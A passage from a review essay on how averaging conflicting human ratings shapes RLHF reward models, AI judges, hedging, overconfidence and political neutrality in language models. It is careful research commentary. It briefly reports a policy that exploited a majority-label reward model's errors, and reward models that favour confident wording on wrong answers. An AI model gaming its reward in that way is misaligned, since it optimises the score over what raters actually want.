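None of these descriptions mentions a robot stopping halfway between two goals. The description of the two-goal maze is the most ambiguous, because Poddar and colleagues say that the reward averaged over the two goals. But simply averaging votes wouldn't normally put the highest reward in the middle of a maze.

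The simulated raters always preferred whichever position was fewer steps from their own goal. In a straight corridor 100 steps long, with goals at steps 25 and 75, the midpoint is 25 steps from each goal. Each rater prefers it to half of all positions, so its Borda score is 0.5. One rater prefers a position on a goal to every other position, and the other rater prefers it to a quarter of them, so it scores about 0.63. The pooled reward should therefore have a peak at each goal and a dip between them. The result can differ in a maze with branches, but a policy that ends up somewhere useless may also have learned from an inaccurate reward.

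A compromise was very unlikely in the robot-arm task, although the arm moves continuously and could in principle have released the box between the two spots. Each rater values a box on their preferred spot at 1 and a box released anywhere else at 0.01 or less, so a box placed halfway is no better for them than one on the other rater's spot. The policy also learned from recorded runs by a planner that always aimed for one of the two spots, with some noise, so those runs included few halfway placements.

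The bowl task is the clearest case of majority dominance, but the majority's choice didn't have to win here either. If three of five raters ranked the desk first and the sofa second, while the other two ranked the sofa first and the desk last, the sofa's Borda score would be 0.85 and the desk's 0.60, so pooling would pick the sofa over the majority's first choice. Poddar and colleagues gave their five raters random rankings, and the desk happened to win. They also ran a version with 100 raters. With that many random rankings, each place's Borda score should be close to 0.5, and the conflicting labels would mostly cancel out.

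So these tasks give decent evidence that one pooled reward serves a divided population badly, but very little evidence that it does so by producing compromises. A robot that picks one of two spots at random fails half its users, but it isn't compromising, because it always picks a spot that some of them wanted.

### The lunar lander and the banana

In *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) used a simulated lunar lander and a real robot. The lander had two conflicting tasks, which were to land softly on a pad or to stay in the air as long as possible. The robot had to put a banana on one of three shelves. The top shelf had some space but usually held cooked meals, the middle one was for fruit but so full that something might fall off, and the bottom one had plenty of room but held toys. Raters ranked six recorded runs at a time. The learned reward was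 a weighted sum of features such as speed and path length.

Myers and colleagues simulated 100 pairs of raters with randomly chosen weights and had each pair answer 15 ranking questions. A model with two rewards became more accurate as it received more answers. The typical error of a model with one reward stayed roughly the same, but its average error rose, mostly because of pairs whose weights were far apart.

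Some of what looks like a failure to learn is unavoidable, because the error measure adds up the squared distances from the learned weights to each rater's true weights. If the two raters' weights are a distance d apart, the lowest error a single set of weights can reach is d²/2, at the midpoint, however much data is used. Copying one rater perfectly gives a higher error, d². The flat error therefore doesn't show whether the pooled reward blended the two raters' preferences or matched one rater's.

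Myers and colleagues trained lander policies only on rewards from their mixture method, which learns several reward functions at once, so their results do not show how a policy trained on the single pooled reward would behave. That lander might have landed, hovered until it ran out of time, or hovered for a while and then landed. The last of these could have partly satisfied both groups.

They also tested a single-reward baseline on rankings from real people. In the lander study, 24 participants ranked runs after reading one of the two instructions, which the learning algorithm couldn't see. In the robot study, 26 participants worked in pairs and ranked runs by their own preferences. The table shows the average log-probability that each model gave to the participants' later rankings, where higher is better.

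| Study | Single-reward baseline | Two rewards | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | −8.23 | −5.91 | below 0.001 |
| Robot and shelves | −5.21 | −4.70 | 0.11 |

There are 720 ways to rank six runs, so random guessing gives a log-probability of −6.58. The lander baseline did worse than this. Because it added up the features of the top-ranked runs and scaled the result to a fixed length, it couldn't match guessing by giving every run the same score, as an ordinary pooled model always can. At least some of its deficit therefore comes from its crude construction rather than from disagreement among the raters. On the robot, where the participants had their own preferences, the difference could be due to chance.

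### Sixty simulated raters and a missing majority

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) simulated 60 raters who made 971 comparisons of written answers to 20 prompts. Twenty raters preferred concise answers of 20 to 35 words, twenty preferred detailed answers of 60 to 90 words, and twenty preferred technical or formal answers of 40 to 60 words. A pooled reward model correctly predicted 46.9% of the choices in the test set, while separate models for three clusters of raters predicted 67.9%.

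Gopinadh and colleagues conclude that pooling lets the majority dominate, but their three groups each had 20 raters, so none was a majority. They report that the pooled model was right 56.2% of the time for the group they call the majority, and 41.2% and 40.3% of the time for the two they call minorities.

The percentages are precise enough to reconstruct the test set. They fit 243 comparisons exactly, of which 96 came from the supposed majority and 80 and 67 from the other two groups. Each rater judged 15 to 18 prompts, so these numbers correspond to six, five and four raters. That leaves 14 of the "majority" raters in the training set, against 15 and 16 from the "minority" groups. The group that supposedly dominated the training had the fewest raters in it. (This assumes that the results are for the three groups as programmed. If they are for the clusters that the method found, which matched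 those groups only loosely, the training numbers could be different.)

With so few test comparisons, the gap between groups is also weak evidence of unfairness. Three equally well-served groups of this size would typically show a gap of about nine percentage points between best and worst by chance. The gap was 15.9 points for the pooled model and 9.6 for the separate models. Gopinadh and colleagues treat the 9.6 points as remaining unfairness, but they could easily be noise. The overall improvement of 21 points is much too large to be noise, so separating the raters clearly helped.

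The pooled model's poor result is harder to explain. Its 46.9% is below the 50% expected from guessing, though with 243 comparisons the difference could be chance. The three groups' labels may have largely cancelled out, or the model may have been too simple. It was a linear model (logistic regression) whose inputs were a numerical summary of the prompt and the difference between summaries of the two answers. The prompt summary stays the same if the answers swap places, so it can't help the model learn which answer is better. The model also had no direct measure of answer length, although much of the groups' disagreement was about length. The raters followed their group's preference only 80–85% of the time, although Gopinadh and colleagues call the setting noise-free.

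The design contains a natural compromise, because the technical group's preferred length falls between the other two. If raters like an answer more the closer it is to their preferred length, medium-length answers beat both short and long ones two to one, so a pooled model should score them highest. Gopinadh and colleagues don't report which lengths the pooled model scored highest, and they didn't train a policy whose answers could be measured. Even if medium-length answers had scored highest, they would have been the technical group's favourite rather than answers that nobody wanted.

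### Simulated raters and generated text

In one of Poddar and colleagues' experiments with language reward models, two simulated raters judged sentences about pets. Both liked birds best and rabbits least, but one preferred dogs to cats and the other the reverse. A pooled reward model built on GPT-2 predicted 94.9% of all choices but only 63.3% of those between cats and dogs. The raters disagreed on only one of the six possible pairings, so a model can have high overall accuracy and still mispredict one rater's choices between cats and dogs.

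Poddar and colleagues attribute the better-than-chance result to majority dominance, since their datasets were unbalanced. But each sentence in the data was about only one kind of animal, so the reward model had no compromise to favour, such as a sentence saying that cats and dogs both make good pets.

A full test would train a language model on the pooled reward and examine what it writes. The closest experiment is in *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), where GPT-2 learned to write the positive text that a majority wanted, but not the short text that a minority wanted. The groups weren't opposed, since each was indifferent to what the other cared about, and short, positive text would have suited both. I found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that trains a language model on directly opposed simulated raters and then examines its answers for hedging or compromise.

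Such an experiment could establish cause, which data from deployed chatbots can't. The experimenter could train on each group alone, then on both together, and see whether the compromise appears only when the groups are pooled. But no simulation can show how common the problem is, because the experimenter decides how much the raters value the middle. In the robot-arm task it was nearly worthless to everyone, while with the bell curves it was worth three quarters as much as a favourite. Researchers would have to study real raters to learn which of these is closer to how people judge a chatbot's answer about abortion or closing the main street.

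## Reward models trained on real disagreements

Few public preference datasets keep each rater's own judgments, so researchers usually can't tell which pairs of answers divided raters. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) released the individual judgments behind two existing datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in *Diverging Preferences*. They then trained reward models on the data and found that when raters disagreed about two answers, the models tended to favour one almost as firmly as when raters agreed.

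### How often raters disagree

In MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs of answers, mostly to requests from real chatbot users. Each person chose the better answer or called a tie, and those who chose one said whether it was significantly or slightly better. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strong preferences are, notes that two of the four were ordinary crowdworkers and two had a graduate degree in the relevant subject. In HelpSteer2, which contains about 12,000 pairs, three to five people scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues turned these scores into preferences by subtracting one answer's score from the other's, treating a difference of one as slight and anything larger as significant.

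A pair of answers counts as having diverging preferences if some raters preferred one answer and some the other, unless every preference was slight. A three-to-one split is enough. Such pairs make up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The HelpSteer2 figure includes pairs that the dataset's developers left out of the public version because raters disagreed so much about them.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same judgments in *Diffusion Reward Models*. Counting slight preferences too, they found that raters preferred different answers in 45.64% of MultiPref pairs. Strong preferences conflict less often. Zhang and colleagues found that in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one rater who significantly preferred it.

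Raters sometimes disagree without preferring opposite answers. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five raters compared 120 pairs of answers, and 63% of their disagreements were between a rater who saw a tie and one who preferred an answer. Zhang and colleagues' definition excludes these cases.

Disagreement about individual answers can also disappear from overall results. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that MultiPref's crowdworkers and experts disagreed substantially about individual pairs of answers but ranked the six language models that wrote them in the same order.

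### What raters disagree about

Zhang and colleagues read samples of contested pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. They developed the categories using 100 pairs from each dataset. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 more from each, and their labels agreed moderately well with one another. A pair can fall into several categories, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

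| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether gold or silver makes a better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A list or headings for comparing two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | Describing a database server or acting as one | 20% | 22% |
| Taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Errors | A wrong method for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |
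| Complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways to reject a loaded question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal over safety | Whether to describe physical discipline for pets | 16% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | Whether to plan a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal over ability | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |

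Length is the largest cause of disagreement in both datasets. In the necklace example, both answers, as quoted, hedge instead of choosing between gold and silver. The long one lists factors to consider, and the short one leaves the choice to personal preference. The raters disagreed about how long the hedge should be.

These data are better evidence about how reward models handle disagreements about style than about politics or morals. None of the ten categories is a clash of political or moral opinion like the one over the main street, although the refusals come close. For most of the requests, a compromise answer would be one of medium length or with a little formatting, and few people would mind getting it.

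Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than mistakes. *JudgeProfile* (2026) found something similar in a small study of 23 cases, nearly all contested. Pairs of raters agreed on which answer was better overall in 246 of 396 comparisons (62%), but they agreed on which was better in a single respect in 1,003 of 1,087 (92%). The raters apparently saw the same strengths and weaknesses but weighed them differently.

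Summaries seem to be different. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that researchers comparing summaries agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest. Agreement rose to about 95% after they discussed the comparisons. People who differ only in taste would have little reason to change their minds, so many of the original disagreements were probably oversights or close calls, though some people may have given way. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) goes further and suggests that some ratings do not express a settled preference.

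### Firm scores on contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained separate reward models for the two datasets, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model. They trained some on a single aggregated label for each pair and others on every rater's label. Most used the Bradley-Terry loss. For HelpSteer2, they also trained regression models, which predict the 1-to-5 scores directly. They tested each model on 500 held-out examples and measured how strongly it favoured the answer it scored higher.

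The regression model trained on aggregated scores shows the pattern. On average, the gap between its two scores was

- 1.57 points when no rater opposed the majority's choice,
- 1.22 points on contested pairs,
- 1.34 points on contested pairs where each answer had a rater who significantly preferred it, and
- 0.86 points when most raters called a tie.

The gap was 22% smaller on contested pairs than on agreed ones, but only 15% smaller on the pairs with the strongest disagreement. If conflicting judgments had cancelled out, those pairs should have had some of the smallest gaps.

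Zhang and colleagues describe the models' preferences on contested pairs as akin to those on agreed pairs, even when the models learn from every label. That slightly overstates the result for this regression model, because 1.22 is about halfway between the figures for agreed preferences and for ties. But the gaps are useless for picking out the contested pairs. The last column of the table shows how often a randomly chosen pair with a strong clash has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen pair without one, which would be 50% by chance.

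| Reward model | Average preference when raters agree | Average preference when raters see a tie | Strongly contested pair has the smaller gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 79% | 66% | 46% |
| MultiPref, Bradley-Terry, all labels | 67% | 58% | 44% |
| HelpSteer2, Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 75% | 67% | 48% |
| HelpSteer2, Bradley-Terry, all labels | 72% | 63% | 49% |
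| HelpSteer2, regression, aggregated scores | 1.57 points | 0.86 points | 49% |
| HelpSteer2, regression, all scores | 0.68 points | 0.34 points | 48% |

(The Bradley-Terry percentages are the predicted chance that a rater prefers the model's favourite, so they can't fall below 50%. The last column may dip below 50% because the pairs without a clash include ties, which get small gaps.)

Learning from every label lowers the models' confidence, as the arithmetic in the first section suggests. On MultiPref, the average preference on agreed pairs falls from 79% to 67%. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, also found smaller gaps when Bradley-Terry models learned from vote shares instead of majority labels. But in Zhang and colleagues' figures, the gaps shrink for ties and agreed preferences as well as for the pairs that divide people.

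A reward model is also right to favor one answer on some contested pairs. When three out of four raters prefer an answer, a well-calibrated model should predict a 75% chance that a rater will prefer it. The MultiPref model trained on all labels predicts an average of only 67% even when no rater opposes the majority, a figure that would fit a two-to-one split. Its main fault is therefore treating nearly every pair as mildly contested, rather than being too confident about the contested ones.

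### Why the votes don't carry over to new answers

In theory, when raters split evenly between two answers, a reward model should score them equally. This result applies to pairs whose votes were in the training data, provided the model can assign any score to each answer. For new answers, the model has to base its scores on patterns it learned from other pairs.

Answer length is one example of how this could go wrong. Suppose 60% of raters prefer longer answers, and the reward model learns to add 0.41 to the score for every extra hundred words. If one answer is a hundred words longer than another, the model correctly predicts a 60–40 split. If it is three hundred words longer, the score gap is 1.22 and the model predicts 77–23. But the raters who prefer short answers are still 40% of the pool, and they probably dislike the very long answer even more, so the true split could still be 60–40,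 with stronger feelings on both sides. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would fit their finding that the regression model's score gaps were larger where raters disagreed strongly.

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, found a related weakness in an older reward model, a version of DeBERTa popular at the time. They took 150 pairs of answers from six datasets and asked three people to guess how ten others would divide between the two answers. They compared these guesses with the share the reward model predicted.

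The correlation was 0.802 on prompts with a single correct answer and 0.572 on prompts with several acceptable answers, such as one about the best season of the year. This comparison could exaggerate the difference, because correlations tend to be lower when the true shares are close together, and people may divide more evenly on questions of taste. The average error is a fairer measure, and it was also worse on prompts with several acceptable answers, at 26 percentage points against 16. However, the "population" figures were only three people's guesses, and nobody polled the users.

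As a partial remedy, Padmakumar and colleagues also had Llama-3 70B, a larger language model, judge each training pair ten times. They changed the loss so that the reward model had to score the two answers further apart when the ten judgments agreed. This raised the correlation to 0.626 on prompts with several acceptable answers and left it almost unchanged on the others. The improvement is modest, and the method uses variation in one model's judgments as a substitute for variation in human opinion.

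### What contested comparisons add to training

Developers could remove contested pairs from the training data, but an early study by Gooding and Mansoor suggests that this has a drawback. They used existing human comparisons of machine-written summaries to build four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: one with the highest agreement among raters, one with the lowest, one with a spread of agreement levels, and one sampled at random. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set.

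The model trained on a spread of agreement levels was the most accurate on held-out comparisons, and the one trained on the lowest agreement was clearly the least accurate. Gooding and Mansoor also compared the models' scores with expert ratings of other summaries. The low-agreement model's scores correlated at −0.13 with coherence and 0.09 with relevance, so it had learned almost nothing about either. For the model trained on the spread, the correlations were 0.54 and 0.74. The high-agreement model's scores correlated best with factual consistency, at 0.75, compared with 0.35 for the model trained on the spread.

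The low-agreement result looks more like conflicting labels cancelling out than the reward model learning to prefer compromise. But raters often disagreed because the two summaries were about equally good. In one comparison that split 22 raters evenly, both summaries were about whether to revisit childhood places on a road trip or see new ones, so there were no opposing preferences to compromise between.

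### The missing third answer

Zhang and colleagues' results count against the simple hypothesis that pooling produces blandness by making the model indifferent between opposing answers. If it did, contested pairs should have similar scores. As the first section showed, strong training can also turn a fairly small preference for one answer into a policy that almost always writes it. Zhang and colleagues worry that such models learn to serve a single perspective, which is closer to majority dominance than to compromise.

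This evidence can't rule out a compromise answer, however, because each test compares only two answers. In one example from the theory section, A beat B by 60 to 40, but a hedge beat both.

The score a reward model gives a middle answer depends partly on how highly raters value that answer. Many people who want 50 or 350 words would happily accept 150, but half an answer to a request that some raters think is dangerous may satisfy nobody. A reward model might therefore favor a compromise on length, but favor either a full answer or a refusal when raters disagree about whether to refuse.

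Researchers could check this by having raters compare a third answer with the other two and seeing how the reward model scores it. MultiPref has about two pairs of answers per prompt, so many prompts probably already have a third answer, though it won't always be a compromise between the other two.

The reward models in these experiments are also old. Besides the ones they trained, Zhang and colleagues tested two large models from 2024 on MultiPref. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B gave the response it scored higher an average 84% chance of being preferred when raters agreed, and still 76% when most of them saw a tie. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward averages 67.8 on the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues report, while a newer Skywork model with 8 billion parameters averages 76.9. Those benchmarks test whether a model ranks the better answer first, so a higher score doesn't show that a model is less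 decisive when people disagree.

A closer follow-up by Fang and colleagues in 2026 used four datasets of split judgments and newer base models. They trained policies against several reward models and graded the results with a separate, stronger one. The policy trained against the majority-label reward model soon scored worse, because it had learned to exploit that model's errors. Reward models trained on majority labels and on vote shares had done about equally well at picking the best of several ready-made answers. Discarding the minority's votes may therefore cause most of its harm under heavy optimisation.

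### AI judges and answers that hold back

Developers also use language models as judges to compare or score answers in place of people. Zhang and colleagues gave such a judge the same kinds of pairs. On MultiPref, it named a winner in 73.8% of contested pairs, 73.1% of agreed ones and 42.6% of ties. On HelpSteer2, the gap between contested and agreed pairs was wider, with a winner named in 57.3% of contested pairs and 64.6% of agreed ones.

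On questions that divided people, the judge also consistently rated some kinds of answer above others. When one answer complied with a sensitive request and the other refused, the one that complied won 68.4% of the time and lost 18.4%. When both refused, answers that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 76.7% of the time. Refusals that plainly stated an inability to comply lost 70.7% of the time. These results may partly reflect the majority view among the human raters, but a judge that nearly always chooses the majority's answer still penalises a model for following the minority's policy.

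Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests with an AI judge. They used a reward model that predicts a spread of opinions to find the 50 most divisive prompts. In 21 of these, some language models complied and others refused, and the judge always preferred the answers that complied. In six others, a model asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and it lost in five of them. Six cases are too few for a reliable rate, but a developer who chose models by such scores would be selecting against refusals and requests for clarification.

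A judge can agree closely with some people's ratings without reflecting the range of human views. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, studied 1,600 summaries that both experts and crowdworkers had rated. One judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. Narayanan found that the crowdworkers' combined ratings were also reliable, so they seem to have valued something different from the experts. Gooding and Mansoor had used only the expert ratings from this dataset because researchers considered the crowdworkers' ratings less reliable. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examined software tasks such as summarising code and found that comparing judges with pooled human labels can make them look as good as people on contested items when a fairer comparison puts people ahead.

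AI judges that give low scores to refusals and clarifying questions can still give high scores to other kinds of hedge. Zhang and colleagues also had a judge score answers to ambiguous requests out of ten. Answers that asked for clarification averaged 6.94, while answers that covered several possible meanings averaged 8.48. The two sets may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that a model trained or selected for high scores from such a judge would withhold answers less often and combine several answers more often. Some compromise answers could therefore come from a single AI judge's scoring, without any averaging over raters.

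## Hedging in trained language models and its possible causes

Several things besides averaging conflicting human ratings could make a model hedge, including AI judges. These have to be ruled out before a hedge can be attributed to averaging.

Hedging about facts differs from hedging about contested values. "I think the capital is Nouakchott" hedges about a fact. Researchers can check answers worded this way against an answer key, and if they are nearly always right, the model hedges too much. A model hedges about values when it lists considerations for and against closing a town's main street but takes no position. Every sentence in that list may be confident, and no answer key can settle whether the model should have taken a side.

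### Instructions to reward humility

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) reported that InstructGPT, one of the first chat-style models trained with RLHF, sometimes hedged too much. When asked a simple question, it sometimes said that there was no single answer and gave several, even when the context made one of them fairly clear.

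They suspected that the model over-hedged partly because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility, or willingness to admit the limits of one's knowledge. Raters following that instruction would tend to choose answers that hedged, and the reward model would learn to score hedging highly. It would have learned this even if all of the roughly 40 raters had applied the instruction identically, or if it had been trained on the choices of any one of them. Over-hedging with this cause would therefore not come from averaging conflicting ratings.

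Two raters gave the same judgment 72.6% of the time. That rate could arise if every comparison split about 84 to 16, or if 45% of comparisons were unanimous and the other 55% split evenly. The second pattern would leave far more room for opposing camps. The figure is also an average over all kinds of request, from summaries to story-writing, so it is weak evidence of how much raters disagreed on the questions where InstructGPT hedged.

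Averaging is an odd explanation for this fault, because raters have little reason to disagree about a simple question with a clear answer. A rater who didn't know the answer might have preferred a list that was likely to contain it, but that preference would reflect one person's caution rather than a compromise between raters.

Still, Ouyang and colleagues offered only a suspicion about something they noticed while using the model. They didn't count the hedges or retrain the model with different instructions to see whether the hedging stopped.

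### More confident wording after training

Later studies of factual questions mostly found too little hedging rather than too much. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models available in 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. With a plain prompt, only 5% of answers expressed any confidence or doubt. Across prompts that asked for reasoning or a level of certainty, 20% of answers expressed certainty and 14% expressed doubt.

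The models' confident answers were wrong 47% of the time and their hedged answers 68% of the time. Hedging was therefore some indication that an answer was wrong, but judged against the answer key, the models hedged too little.

Zhou and colleagues then compared models at different stages of training. In the GPT-3 family, the base model and a version trained only on example answers expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the RLHF version expressed certainty more often. The base and chat versions of LLaMA-2 differed in the same way. This counts against any general claim that training on human ratings makes models hedge.

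Zhou and colleagues' finding doesn't necessarily contradict what Ouyang and colleagues noticed in InstructGPT, another model from the GPT-3 family. Zhou and colleagues counted phrases such as "I'm not sure", whereas InstructGPT's fault was to state quite firmly that a question had no single answer. A model could easily use fewer of those phrases while making that claim more often.

Zhou and colleagues looked for the source of the confidence by testing an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They gave it questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" and varied the wording of the response. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatically confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged responses corresponds to odds of about 360 to 1 in favour of the plain one.

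The preference data used to train that reward model had a much weaker bias against hedges. Expressions of doubt appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones, so a text containing one was the chosen text about 47% of the time. The two measurements aren't strictly comparable, because the test responses differed in little besides their hedges, while the texts in the data differed in many other ways. But at least on trivia questions, the reward model seems to have amplified a slight bias until hedged responses almost always lost, much as it gave firmer scores to the contested pairs in the previous section than the judgments it had learned from.

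Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found a similar bias using numbers instead of words. They asked models to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. Models trained on preferences gave mostly high ratings, while the versions before that training gave a wider spread of ratings.

They also attached made-up confidence ratings to existing answers and measured how two models scored the results. One of them, ArmoRM, scored 97% of good answers and 87% of bad ones higher when they came with high confidence. This preference isn't necessarily a fault for good answers, which deserve confidence, but it is for bad ones. When the better answer in a pair had low confidence and the worse one had high confidence, ArmoRM picked the better answer 41% of the time, down from 92%. The other model, Tulu 2, dropped only from 75% to 64%.

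Leng and colleagues then fine-tuned reward models to score good answers higher when they came with high confidence, and bad answers higher when they came with low confidence. Policies trained against the corrected reward models gave confidence ratings that better matched their accuracy, and they answered questions about as accurately as before or better. The correction reused ordinary preference data with random confidence ratings added. It didn't separate raters into groups or resolve their disagreements, so a good part of the overconfidence must have come from how the reward models scored stated confidence.

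Confident wording matters because people act on it. Zhou and colleagues had participants play a trivia game in which they could rely on an AI agent's answer or choose to look it up. They relied on about 90% of both plain and emphatic answers and chose to look up about 90% of hedged ones. Overconfidence did more lasting damage than over-hedging. When the agent worded some wrong answers confidently early in the game, participants averaged 76% in that phase and only 86% later, after its wording had become reliable. When it instead hedged on some right answers, they averaged 66% at first and 98% later.

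### An AI judge's preference for hedges

Training can also add factual hedges, and the clearest demonstration involves no human raters. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. They examined a widely used dataset in which GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, had rated answers from a pool of 12 models. To limit the effect of length, they kept only pairs of answers whose word counts differed by at most 15%.

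GPT-4V's preferred answers contained 2,664 hedging expressions and the rejected ones 1,794, a ratio of 1.48. The share of answers with at least one hedge differed much less, at 60.6% for preferred answers and 55.5% for rejected ones.

Liang and colleagues then used direct preference optimization to train LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model, on preferences from AI judges. The table shows how often its answers contained a hedge on three benchmarks that test whether models describe things that aren't in the picture.

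| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| AMBER | 79% | 98% |
| Object HalBench | 77% | 100% |
| MMHal-Bench | 11% | 55% |

The total number of hedges rose by a factor of 2.3 across the three benchmarks. Hedges were counted per answer, not per word, so some of the increase could come from longer answers. The list of hedges is also broad and includes words such as "indicating" and "slightly".

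Disagreement among raters can't explain the tilt in GPT-4V's labels, because GPT-4V was the only rater. OpenAI had trained GPT-4V partly on human ratings, so the tilt might come from disagreement among the people who gave them. That would raise the same question about GPT-4V's own training, and answering it would require evidence about how GPT-4V acquired the tilt.

Relabelling the data supports the view that the earlier tilt toward hedging came mainly from GPT-4V's ratings. Liang and colleagues built another preference set from the same pool of candidate answers, this time choosing answers by a measure of how well the image supported them. The preferred answers in this set contained only 1.02 times as many hedges as the rejected ones.

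A preference for hedges can be reasonable here, because if a picture contains no dog, "there appears to be a dog" is a smaller mistake than "there is a dog". Liang and colleagues worry that judges give credit for the wording whether or not the picture supports the claim. When they added hedges, an opening phrase about the visual information and a sentence of filler to 96 answers, the average scores from three recent AI judges rose by 0.17 to 0.20 points. They made all three changes together, so the result doesn't show how much the hedges contributed.

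The OpenAssistant reward model heavily penalised hedges, while GPT-4V rewarded them. Training therefore seems to add or remove hedges about facts depending on how the scorer rates them, which can vary between scorers even when each is perfectly consistent.

### Neutrality on political questions

Averaging is most plausible on political questions, because raters hold opposing views on them. Developers have also decided most openly how they want models to answer these questions.

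OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. The developers wrote five questions on each topic, ranging from charged liberal wording to charged conservative wording. An AI grader, GPT-5 thinking, then scored each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint,
- amplifying the user's political stance,
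- presenting political opinions as the model's own,
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist and the user hasn't asked for a one-sided answer, and
- declining to discuss a political question without a valid reason.

In the main-street example, answers A and B could both lose points for expressing an opinion and for covering one side. Answer C, which lists considerations on both sides, would do very well. Refusing to answer would lose points, but vagueness is not one of the five faults. A model trained to do well on this test would learn to write answers like C even if every rater agreed about the main street.

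OpenAI found that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models, and wrote that it had built the evaluation to "test and train" its models. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That estimate is a poor measure of bias in political answers, because most conversations aren't about politics.

An independent measurement suggests that models are fairly neutral on most topics, but not on all. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) collected about 74,000 passages from 11 models, in 16 languages and on 14 topics. Each model wrote passages for a position, against it, and in response to a neutral request. An AI judge then compared 12,318 pairs of opposing passages and decided whether the model had helped one side more than the other.

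The judge graded 14.5% of the pairs as uneven. On gender, immigration and climate change, between 25% and 40% were uneven. The uneven pairs favoured the side arguing for the position 11.5 times as often as the side arguing against it. Passages arguing against the position were also more hedged, by 0.43 points on a five-point scale, and the difference went the same way in all 16 languages.

The overall rate depends on the judge. Two other AI judges found fewer uneven pairs, and no human raters checked the grades. A pair counts as even-handed if the model declines both requests, so a high score doesn't show that a model argued either side well. Some of the positions are strange to oppose, such as "medical services" or "school systems", so a writer might reasonably hedge more when arguing against them. This can't fully explain the unevenness, because the models were least even-handed on gender,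 immigration and climate change, where opposition is common.

If pooling ratings made models favour the middle, they should hedge about equally on both sides, so the compromise hypothesis alone wouldn't predict uneven hedging. Extra hedging on one side looks more like majority dominance, where the model argues freely for the view that most raters hold and cautiously for the other. It could also come from the text that models learn from before they are trained on ratings, or from developers' rules about sensitive topics. Amayuelas and colleagues had no access to the training data and couldn't trace the cause.

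Their other main result is also relevant to where neutrality comes from. For each model, language and topic, they fitted a simple classifier to separate the passages for and against, then measured where the same model's neutral passages fell between the two. The language of the prompt accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in this neutral point, and the choice of model for only 12%. A model's pattern of neutral points across languages and topics correlated fairly well with the average of the other ten models (0.61).

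If each developer's own raters determined its models' positions, the models would probably differ more. The 11 models came from nine developers in five countries, so their similarity points to something they share, such as overlapping training text. They were also given the same translated prompts, and Amayuelas and colleagues note that their test can't separate the effect of a language from the effect of the particular wordings they chose.

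Small changes in wording affected the scores even more than language did. The ten neutral prompts within a single combination of model, language and topic accounted for 88% of all the variation in the scores. One hedged reply from a chatbot is therefore poor evidence of how it usually answers.

### Narrowing toward one view

Studies using opinion polls have found that preference training can narrow the range of answers a model gives. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from American surveys with the opinions of 60 demographic groups. Some models trained on human feedback put nearly all their probability on one option. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which reflects the dominant view in some groups but not the spread of views within them.

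A modest majority of raters could produce a figure like that. In the first section's example, training at β = 10 turned a 60–40 preference into odds of about 58 to 1, or 98%. This doesn't prove that raters' politics caused the Biden result, since raters may never have compared answers about presidential approval.

Later work supports this. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) found that models generally matched the spread of human survey answers less closely after this kind of training than before it. According to a summary by Amayuelas and colleagues, Faulborn and colleagues (2025) found that instruction-tuned models generally leaned further left, though the measurements often changed with the wording of the prompt.

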